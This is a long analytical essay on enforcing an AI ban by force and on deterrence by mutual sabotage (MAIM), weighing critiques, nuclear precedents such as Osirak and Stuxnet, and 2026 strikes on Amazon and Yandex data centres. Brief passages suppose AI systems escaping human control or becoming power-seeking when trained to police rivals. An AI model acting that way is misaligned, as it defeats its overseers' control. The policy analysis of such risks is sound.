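An attack can be illegal and still be right. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, and an independent commission of experts later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate", because diplomacy had failed and the people of Kosovo were in danger. Supporters of enforcing an AI ban by force could make the same argument with more at stake, since anyone who builds an uncontrollable superintelligence endangers eight billion people who never agreed to it. They could compare this to a block of flats, where neighbours may stop a man from mixing explosives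 in his kitchen without waiting for every resident to vote, even if he never agreed to a rule against it.

Opponents of a strike first dispute the evidence, because nobody can see whether a training run will end in catastrophe, whereas neighbours can see explosives. In a 2023 survey cited in the MIRI draft, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to surpass humans at every task. Most respondents put it lower.

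That disagreement can decide whether a strike looks justified. Suppose a project has a chance *p* of killing all eight billion people, and a strike would remove a twentieth of that danger, because other projects would continue. The strike would then save 400 million × *p* lives on average. If it also carried a 1% risk of a war that killed 100 million people, it would kill a million people on average, so it would save more lives than it took if *p* was above 0.25%. With a 5% risk of a war that killed a billion, *p* would have to be above 12.5%. These figures are invented, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for the strike, but well-informed people's estimates of *p* fall on both sides of each threshold.

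The MIRI draft argues that no other field would tolerate even a 10% chance of extinction. This is a good reason for a government to regulate its own companies, even though a mistake would cost money and delay useful products. Bombing another country on the same evidence needs more justification, because a mistake would kill people who were doing nothing wrong.

The states most able to enforce a ban have the largest AI projects, and they may also exempt themselves from it. The resolution on Osirak hinted at a similar complaint when it mentioned that Israel had stayed outside the treaty that Iraq had joined. Yudkowsky answers that the ban must cover every government and army, including those that enforce it. That would meet the objection if the enforcers closed their own projects first and let others check, but not if they could leave once their rivals had given up their chips. The MIRI draft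 requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the remaining members may try to make sure that the departing state cannot build superintelligence, but they would find that hard to do to the United States or China.

A third objection is about consent. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says the world should be ready to destroy an illegal North Korean data centre with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation, which he doubts would follow. If he were wrong, the people most exposed would be South Koreans and Japanese, whose governments would have no seat on MIRI's original council, and North Koreans, who have no say in what their government builds. Supporters can reply that leaving the project alone also imposes a risk without consent, on the people who would die in an AI catastrophe. That is true, but the attacker should still ask those it can.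 A coalition could give the countries within range of retaliation a vote on any strike. It would lose some speed and perhaps some credibility, since North Korea might hope to frighten its neighbours into voting no.

### State force and private violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. Some commentators linked the suspect to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and acknowledged that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there.

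Yudkowsky wrote his essay after this attack, partly to answer people who say that anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction must favour violence. He thinks private violence would not even achieve its aim, because others would take over the work of a researcher or executive who disappeared, and competitors would buy the chips of a company that collapsed. Only a rule that applied everywhere could stop the development of superintelligence, and a lone attacker cannot impose one. He also expects such attacks to turn the public against the cause.

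Yudkowsky's moral distinction depends on whether people can avoid the force. In a well-run country, people can learn the law beforehand and expect the police to leave them alone if they obey it and pay their taxes. They can't avoid attacks by strangers with petrol bombs in the same way, because they can't learn every stranger's rules. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that states also use force capriciously, and that Parliament fought Charles I because the king was breaking the rules. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky accepts that lawful force can be unjust.

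His test also rules out some attacks by states. If a government bombs a rival's data centre without warning while its own laboratories keep working, the rival had no rule to follow, so the attack fails much as the attack on Altman's house does.

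## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would warn their rivals well in advance that they would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, hoping never to have to do so. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. They did not want a ban, and under their strategy the United States would go on competing in AI and keep advanced chips away from terrorists, while the great powers used threats to deter one another from the most dangerous projects.

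### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government need not predict whether a rival would lose control of superintelligence or dominate the world with it, because either outcome would endanger that government. A rival that kept control might soon have weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including a way to disarm other countries' nuclear forces.

Domination is a danger only if the leader gets far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader would. When they wrote in 2025, China was about six months behind the United States and progress was fairly steady. China could probably steal an American model, and a country that protected its nuclear forces well could still retaliate against a rival with better AI.

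*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is the main answer to this and other criticisms. Adam Khoja also works at the Center for AI Safety. They argue that a small lead could grow suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Sam Altman has talked of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a country that automated its research three months before its rival would do two and a half years' worth of work before the rival's automated research began.

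The proposed response escalates in steps, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then kinetic attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. In a later review of the debate, Delaney includes killing AI researchers and using nuclear weapons among the possible steps, though he thinks each step is less likely than the one before it.

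Most people in this debate assume that the United States leads and China makes the threats. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that accompanied the strategy, describes the reverse case, in which Washington might rationally threaten Chinese data centres with cyberattacks if Beijing were about to reach superintelligence first. An American who finds that reasonable should expect a Chinese official to reason the same way.

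### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term MAIM in making two claims. The first is that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation, because large projects are easy to sabotage and rivals have strong reasons to sabotage them. The second is that governments should make this arrangement more stable. Someone could accept the first claim as a description and still reject the second as policy.

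The description of deterrence by sabotage is fairly accurate about what states could do. Frontier projects depend on very large sites, and their security is poor. Barnett and Scher would prefer a coordinated halt, but they too think mutual threats of sabotage may be the default.

The theory of deterrence by sabotage is weaker as an account of what states are doing. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr, in the early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in terms of such deterrence. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and most Chinese experts see a long contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Some covert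 sabotage may have gone unreported, but a state can't deter a rival with a threat that it hasn't made and that the rival doesn't know about.

### What the scheme needs

For MAIM to work, each government has to be able to see when a rival's project becomes dangerous and disable it in time. Each also has to understand what would trigger an attack, and expect that if it holds back, the others will too.

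Barnett and Scher point out that states can improve their ability both to monitor rival projects and to sabotage them. Many of the stabilising measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* would do that. Governments would improve their cyber capabilities so that they needed missiles less. They would agree on the order of steps in the escalation ladder, so that neither side mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would use inspections to tell dangerous projects from data centres that merely run chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose continuing talks about where the limits lie, and ask states not to fortify their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation.

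"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends building large data centres in remote places. During the Cold War the United States put its land-based missiles in thinly populated parts of states such as Montana and North Dakota, partly to keep cities out of the line of fire. Putting data centres in remote places would likewise reduce the number of people an attack killed. That would make an attack easier to order, and so make the threat of one more believable to rivals. A company that wants a site near a city so that it can serve customers quickly would have little reason to build elsewhere unless the government required it.

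Keeping projects vulnerable to sabotage makes it harder to protect them from terrorists and criminals. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose raising American laboratories to the highest level of cybersecurity, since a rival that can monitor and disrupt them by hacking has less need of missiles. But the same strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory could in principle have security that stops criminals but not Chinese intelligence, which has far better hackers. However, it could not be sure of getting the level right, and criminals get better at hacking over time.

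Russia complicates the bargain of mutual restraint. Its AI programme is weak, so it has little to give up and cannot hope to win a race. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such a country might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. An understanding between the United States and China would not solve this problem unless it also reassured Russia.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

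MAIM is named after MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make MAD work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The table draws on their list and on replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Threatened sabotage (MAIM) |
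|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's project is becoming dangerous |
| Purpose of the response | To punish the attacker | To stop the project |
| Warning | Missiles in flight are visible | Spies or inspectors have to find out what a project can do |
| Attribution | The victim must know whom to hit back | Not essential, because the project fails whoever sabotaged it |
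| Survival of the means to respond | Some weapons survive a first strike | A state can sabotage a rival even if its own project has been hit, but the rival may fortify |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Uncertain |
| Danger of accidents | A warhead does not launch itself | An AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Decades of doctrine and practice | Very little so far |
| Cost of waiting | Small, if enough weapons would survive | Possibly the last chance to act |

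The original comparison between MAIM and MAD was partly confused. Wildeford and Delaney objected that a state might not know whose AI had attacked it, but a defender of the paper replied in the comments that MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD a teaching aid. They say MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most sabotage under MAIM would be preventive rather than preemptive, though they argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war.

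The comparison with Iran provides little evidence about whether the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States or China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first. A president who received a doubtful report of incoming missiles could wait, since enough submarines would survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival has the feared capability, so it must rely on a forecast. There is no obvious moment to act, because models will probably keep getting a little better at research each month.

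A government has a reason to attack early if a rival's project may soon be beyond the reach of sabotage. Suppose analysts expect this to happen at some point in the next twelve months, with each month equally likely. A government that waits three months for better intelligence runs a 25% risk of acting too late, and one that waits six months runs a 50% risk. If it thinks acting too late means subjugation, it may attack even if it is quite unsure whether the project is dangerous at all. A rival that realizes this has reason to hide its work or finish faster, which shortens the time its opponent has to decide. The same logic applies to preventive war in general.

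### Is the trigger clear enough?

A red line is a limit that would bring a response if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as one, and say that sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on their own. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late and is too unclear. A recursion might be over before anyone could respond. A laboratory could also approach the line gradually (strategists call this salami slicing), with AI doing slightly more of the research each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

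Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Nobody can settle this factual disagreement by looking at ordinary AI progress, because progress during a recursion would not be ordinary. Delaney notes that the scheme needs AI progress to happen at a moderate speed. If progress is too fast, China won't notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

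They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still restrain people. Delaney adds that Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but are probably more careful as a result.

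A threat can be vague and still work, but in these examples both sides can see the event that would trigger a response. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and a radar operator can see a Russian jet. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for Taiwan, but an invasion would be unmistakable. With AI, a state might be unsure both where the line is and whether its rival has crossed it.

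Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when the line has been crossed, but is supposed to get them by threatening to punish a crossing it can't yet see. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, though he points out that states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

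Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a gradual solution in which states begin with the spying and sabotage they can already do, then agree to verification later because they prefer it to living with the threat of sabotage. This is plausible where states can spy well enough to make a crude threat at first. Where they can't, the early stage would be the most dangerous, because states would have the worst information about rival projects and be most in the habit of sabotaging them.

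Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which outsiders can see far more easily than a recursion. But an early line also holds back a great deal of useful AI, and the scheme would then resemble a ban enforced by threats, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had hoped to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that better transparency could support earlier limits with wider safety margins.

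### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the strategy (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that a state has almost nothing more to lose by defying the threat than by giving in. It loses its programme if it gives in or if it is attacked, but defiance might succeed.

A calculation shows when this objection holds. Let *G* be what a state gains by finishing first, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents this, and *L* any further loss the state suffers if it does. Let *R* be the value of stopping voluntarily. *G*, *L* and *R* are measured against having no project while the rival carries on. Racing is then worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *sL* on average, so the state should stop if this is less than *R*, which is the case when *s* is greater than (*G* − *R*) / (*G* + *L*). The table gives this threshold for *G* = 100.

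| | Attack costs only the project (*L* = 0) | Attack also costs as much as the prize (*L* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival carries on (*R* = 0) | 100% | 50% |
| Rival stops too (*R* = 50) | 50% | 25% |

The RAND objection describes the top left corner of the table, where even near-certain sabotage would not deter. Abecassis thinks sabotage is far from certain to succeed. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, both sides sabotaged each other and slowed down, but neither stopped. He concludes that MAIM would have to threaten punishment as well as failure (the right-hand column), which means threatening attacks on things other than AI, with a much greater risk of war.

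The bottom left corner shows that, with these figures, a believable promise that the rival will stop too deters as much as a punishment as large as the prize, without threatening anyone. But the promise only deters if the state can check that the rival is keeping it, so the scheme relies on verification even where it appears to rely on fear.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection differently. They don't believe a state would race at any cost if it expected a firm response. Even if it did, they say, the threats would be useful. The state might avoid the riskiest methods if those drew the most severe attacks, and it would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other governments would have ample evidence that it was belligerent.

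The last of these arguments is the weakest, because a country might put its data centres underground in response to a threat to bomb them. Mazarr wants both powers to protect and disperse their AI infrastructure so that neither is tempted to strike. Underground data centres would therefore be reassuring under his proposal, though they would be a reason for alarm under MAIM.

The threat of sabotage must also be credible, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that it can itself be deterred. They cite a 2018 American policy document under which the United States might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China believed this, it might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

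Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague deterrents work. If the threat works as well as they suggest, it should also make China hesitate to sabotage an American data centre. They could reply, probably correctly, that most cyberattacks on an AI project would be far less severe than a national blackout. But then only threats of mild attacks are believable, and Abecassis doubts that these would deter anyone.

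Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American nuclear strategy, addressed a similar problem by imagining two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), applies this image to the AI race, which he also compares to two drivers heading straight for each other. The image fits the MAIM ladder too. A state that carries out a small cyberattack has not chosen war, but it has increased the chance that events get out of hand. Because neither side fully controls what happens next, the threat is believable and the rival may back down.

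### Does it calm the race or make it worse?

Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other's AI projects with near paranoia and that the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also object that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They say the critics' complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, since spies would misjudge progress and governments would panic even if nobody had written about MAIM. In their view, agreed escalation ladders and inspections could only help.

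Their reply answers critics who compare MAIM with a world at peace, because the better comparison is with the race that would otherwise take place, which could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes both MAIM and racing, accepts that either would raise the risk of escalation. But the reply assumes that governments will come to see a rival's AI as a threat to their survival even without MAIM. If Mazarr is right that they don't yet see it that way, an official doctrine of sabotage might persuade them to. Agreed escalation ladders and inspections could be useful without such a doctrine.

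*Against racing to AGI* adds that the scheme works only if the people who matter already understand and believe in it, and there are many of them, including company executives and the officers who run cyber operations. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy remarked that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Another worry is that countries in a long standoff would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals. Training them to do this might make them more inclined to seek power, which would increase the risk of losing control of them, a risk MAIM was partly meant to reduce.

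Hendrycks and Khoja's aim for MAIM is more modest than its name suggests. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that any such regime will be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

The RAND critics had not changed their minds by 2026, but two of the three had started to offer alternatives. Mazarr calls MAIM "compelling" but still rejects it, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment that would let one country dominate the rest. He concedes that fears could change if a single decisive threshold did appear. Another of the critics, Karl Mueller, co-wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes making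 AI infrastructure more resilient, whereas MAIM relies on keeping it vulnerable.

### Which disputes are about facts

In December 2025 Delaney broke the argument into three predictions and estimated the odds of each. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three coming true is then roughly 25%.

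Delaney's 25% estimate is broadly consistent with his earlier article with Wildeford, which said that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs, rising to 39% if each is ten points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower. He notes that the predictions affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back hard.

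His figures give a 42% chance that China attacks, and in two-fifths of those cases the United States does not back down. Together they imply, though he does not say so, a 17% chance that the United States defies serious sabotage, which could easily lead to war. The odds also leave out the best outcome for a deterrent, in which the threat alone is enough. His second prediction requires attacks that cause a real delay, so a threat that made attacks unnecessary would count as a failure.

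The speed of a recursion, the quality of intelligence and the length of the delay that sabotage would cause are questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them with much confidence. Whether people should want MAIM to work also depends on what they value. Delaney compares a future that the United States and China share after a long joint slowdown with one that the United States dominates after racing ahead unopposed. He also considers a nuclear war that MAIM sets off.

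Suppose that slowing down under MAIM, instead of racing, would raise the chance of making superintelligence safe from 50% to 80%, and that a nuclear war would be as bad as losing control of AI. The risk of war worth accepting then depends only on how much someone values a future shared with the Chinese government compared with an American one. Someone who values the two equally should accept MAIM if it adds less than about a 37% risk of nuclear war. Someone who thinks the shared future is 70% as good should accept it only if the added risk is below about 11%. For someone who thinks it is 60% as good, MAIM is worse than racing even if it carries no risk of war.

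A supporter of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would advise Washington to have data centres that China could sabotage and contingency plans that stop short of war. Someone who preferred an American victory would advise it to fortify the data centres, threaten severe retaliation for any attack on them, and try to convince Beijing that the United States did not mean to crush it. Both would have reason to fund research on verification and AI safety.

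## What an attack would achieve

If threatening sabotage does not stop a rival, a state has to decide whether an attack would gain enough time to be worth the risk. An attack can destroy chips, buildings and power equipment, but it does little to anything people can copy or remember. DeepSeek's V3 model consists of 671 billion numbers, which take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Developers also save copies of a model while they train it. If they keep a recent copy at another site, they would lose perhaps a few days' work to an attack late in a three-month run, plus the time needed to find other chips.

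A state that has already trained the model its rivals fear can keep using it after an attack, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The attack would still limit how many copies the state could run at once. That would matter a good deal if the state needed a huge number of copies to automate research, but much less if it needed a few to design a weapon.

Published methods would also survive an attack, and so would most researchers, who seldom work in the data centre. The dead would mostly be technicians, guards and people living nearby.

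### How long a loss of computing power lasts

Suppose an attack destroys a share *f* of a state's computing capacity, and the remainder then grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the state has (1 − *f*) × *gᵗ* times its old capacity. It has recovered when this equals 1, which takes

*t* = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year, a state that loses half of it needs about nine months to recover, and one that loses 90% needs about two and a half years. The state also stays that far behind schedule afterwards, because without the attack its capacity would have kept growing. The table shows how the delay changes with the rate of growth.

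| After the attack | Yearly growth | Loses 25% | Loses 50% | Loses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip embargo slows growth | 1.5 times | 9 months | 21 months | 68 months |
| Growth continues as before | 2.5 times | 4 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| A crash programme speeds it up | 4 times | 2 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Growth continues, and training efficiency triples each year | 7.5 times (combined) | 2 months | 4 months | 14 months |

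The bottom row gives the time until the state can again train a model as good as the best it could have trained before the attack. An attack on hardware does not stop people from finding better algorithms, so the state recovers this capability before it recovers its supply of chips.

A chip embargo is the attacker's best way to make the damage last. It would do the most harm to a country that imports its chips, though smuggling or domestic factories would weaken it. As with other chip controls, the United States could use one against China far more easily than China could against it.

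Spreading AI computing capacity across many sites reduces the share that an attacker can destroy. If the United States had half the world's capacity, it would lose 30% of its own in an attack that destroyed the thirteen large sites Epoch AI first counted, which hold about 15% of the world total. It would regain that capacity in less than five months if its capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. One company might lose nearly everything in such an attack. But most AI computing is not used for frontier development, so the government could requisition chips from other uses, although chips scattered across many sites are less useful for a big training run.

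The formula may also overstate the delay, because it assumes that a state which loses half its chips will also halve its purchases. That is reasonable for a company that buys new chips with the income from old ones, but a government with plenty of money could keep buying as planned, as long as the factories still delivered. It would then regain its old capacity in ln(1 + *f*) / ln *g* years, which is about five months if it had lost half its chips and eight months if it had lost 90%.

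Being attacked may make a state try harder. If it lost half its computing power but then multiplied what was left by 4 each year instead of 2.5, after about 18 months it would have more than it would have had without the attack. A company that already buys every chip it can get has little room to speed up like this, but a government that had treated AI as one priority among many has more.

The attacker could strike again, but it would have to destroy 60% of total capacity every year just to stop it growing 2.5-fold annually. If training efficiency also tripled each year, the attacker would have to destroy 87% a year to hold capability constant, which is closer to a permanent air war than to a single raid.

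A nine-month delay could be enough for an attacking state that is a few months behind in a race and only wants to finish first. If the attacker wants nobody to build superintelligence, it has only postponed the problem, unless it uses the time to negotiate a halt or learn how to control such a system.

### The nuclear record

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons, but Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare. Any conclusions about what they achieve must rest on a handful of cases.

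The Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, was probably less dangerous than it looked. It was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and Iraq's foreign suppliers would probably have cut off its fuel if they had caught Iraq cheating. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced that programme onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to make nuclear weapons.

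After the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the country's main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The article treats the attack as an example of what Scott Silverstone, a professor at West Point, calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but makes the attacker less secure in the long term. A weakness of the example is that nobody knows what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived. He was already at war with Iran and might have started a weapons programme anyway. The programme he did start ended only through a later war, over Kuwait, and the inspections that followed.

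Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 had a better result. Chellaney (2025) argues in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that it delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. The political scientist Vipin Narang, in *Seeking the Bomb*, calls the programme "ultimately thwarted", which fits the known facts better, since nobody has found a replacement reactor. But Syria had needed North Korean help to build the first one, had few specialists of its own, and was in a civil war within four years. An American or Chinese AI company has thousands of specialists and would probably have its government's help.

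Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the covert sabotage that MAIM envisages. The computer worm damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Around the end of 2009, Iran took roughly 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges out of service. American officials later told reporters that the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with IAEA records, which show that Iran soon replaced the machines and enriched more uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Iran might have expanded even faster without the sabotage, however, and it may also have lost time because its engineers no longer trusted their equipment. Sabotaging an AI training run might have a similar effect. The developer would lose at most that run, then spend weeks or months finding out which of its other results it could trust.

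### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, so the strikes added about six months.

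The first assessments had varied much more widely. Trump said the programme was "obliterated". The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months in an early report that was leaked, and about a week later the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. Some of these estimates are compatible, because rebuilding an enrichment industry takes much longer than making one bomb from uranium that is already almost pure enough. Iran had about 440 kilograms of such uranium, enough for ten bombs with further enrichment, and as far as anyone knows it still has it.

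An attack on an AI project could cause the same confusion between the time needed to rebuild a facility and the delay to the project. Replacing a ruined data centre might take two years, but a team with a copy of the latest weights and some borrowed chips might finish a dangerous model in a few months. An official could make the attack seem more successful than it was by citing only the two years.

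The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 did not change the American estimate, at least in its first two months. Ynet attributes this partly to American forces concentrating on conventional targets, and partly to there being few major nuclear sites left that they could easily and safely destroy. The uranium is probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. Israel had also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks this made it more doubtful that Iran could build a working bomb. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. That is plausible for bomb design, which few people practise. But far more people know how to train a large AI model, and many of them have worked for more than one company.

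In November, the Israeli expert Ephraim Asculai thought the strikes had delayed Iran significantly but had left it with the resources to rebuild (Cohen 2026, *The threat from Isfahan*).

The attackers also lost much of their ability to monitor what was left. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. It can no longer say where the highly enriched uranium is, or where Iran keeps another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The United States has offered $20 million to informants. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) describes an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but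 the bombing began first, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

Michael Eisenstadt, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, argues that after a strike Iran would probably try to rebuild in small hidden workshops or deeply buried sites. The attackers might then need further strikes and covert operations for months or years. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that an attack can give a false sense of security by driving a programme into hiding. An AI project that went into hiding would probably stop publishing and spread its chips among ordinary buildings. It would lose some efficiency, but its rivals would know less about it when deciding on the next attack than they did before the first.

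### The Amazon sites in the Gulf

Until 2026, nobody could test these arguments against large attacks on data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. The next day, residents of Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not use their phones to pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances.

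Amazon divides each cloud region into zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the Emirates lost two of their three zones at once, which standard recovery plans had not allowed for. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 services there were still down at the end of April and that Amazon expected repairs to take several months. Bahrain lost a second zone that month, and its whole region went offline.

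In mid-September, Amazon gave up on recovering any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company as promising an update "in the coming months" on restoring its Emirati services, and one on Bahrain in early 2027. By then the Bahrain region will have been out of service for most of a year.

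Customers suffered much less damage than the buildings. In March, Amazon began urging its customers in Bahrain to move, and most had done so before the second zone failed. Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* says that a large number were already running their software from other parts of the world. The customers who permanently lost data had kept no copy elsewhere.

The attacks may also make later targets harder to destroy. The Emirates are revising their plans for a very large AI campus and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

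### The Yandex sites in Russia

In September, Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres and telephone networks. It hit at least six data centres, and a bombardment on 23 September cut off the fixed internet connections of about 100,000 homes around Kyiv, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and taxi, payment and cloud services. Its drones hit Yandex data centres at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October.

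The third strike alone disrupted more than 80 services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Banks, supermarkets and railways also had trouble. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that the owner of a dating app with 8,000 users could not reach his backup because it was also in Yandex's cloud.

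A source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months, but service came back much sooner. The key functions of every Yandex service were working by 29 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that the company's engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. According to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, 2.84% of the affected customer data was permanently lost. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

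The effect on Russian AI is less certain. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models, and Vladimir housed the third. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* claimed a delay of years, because sanctions make the Nvidia A100 chips in these machines hard to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* expected a setback for the same reason.

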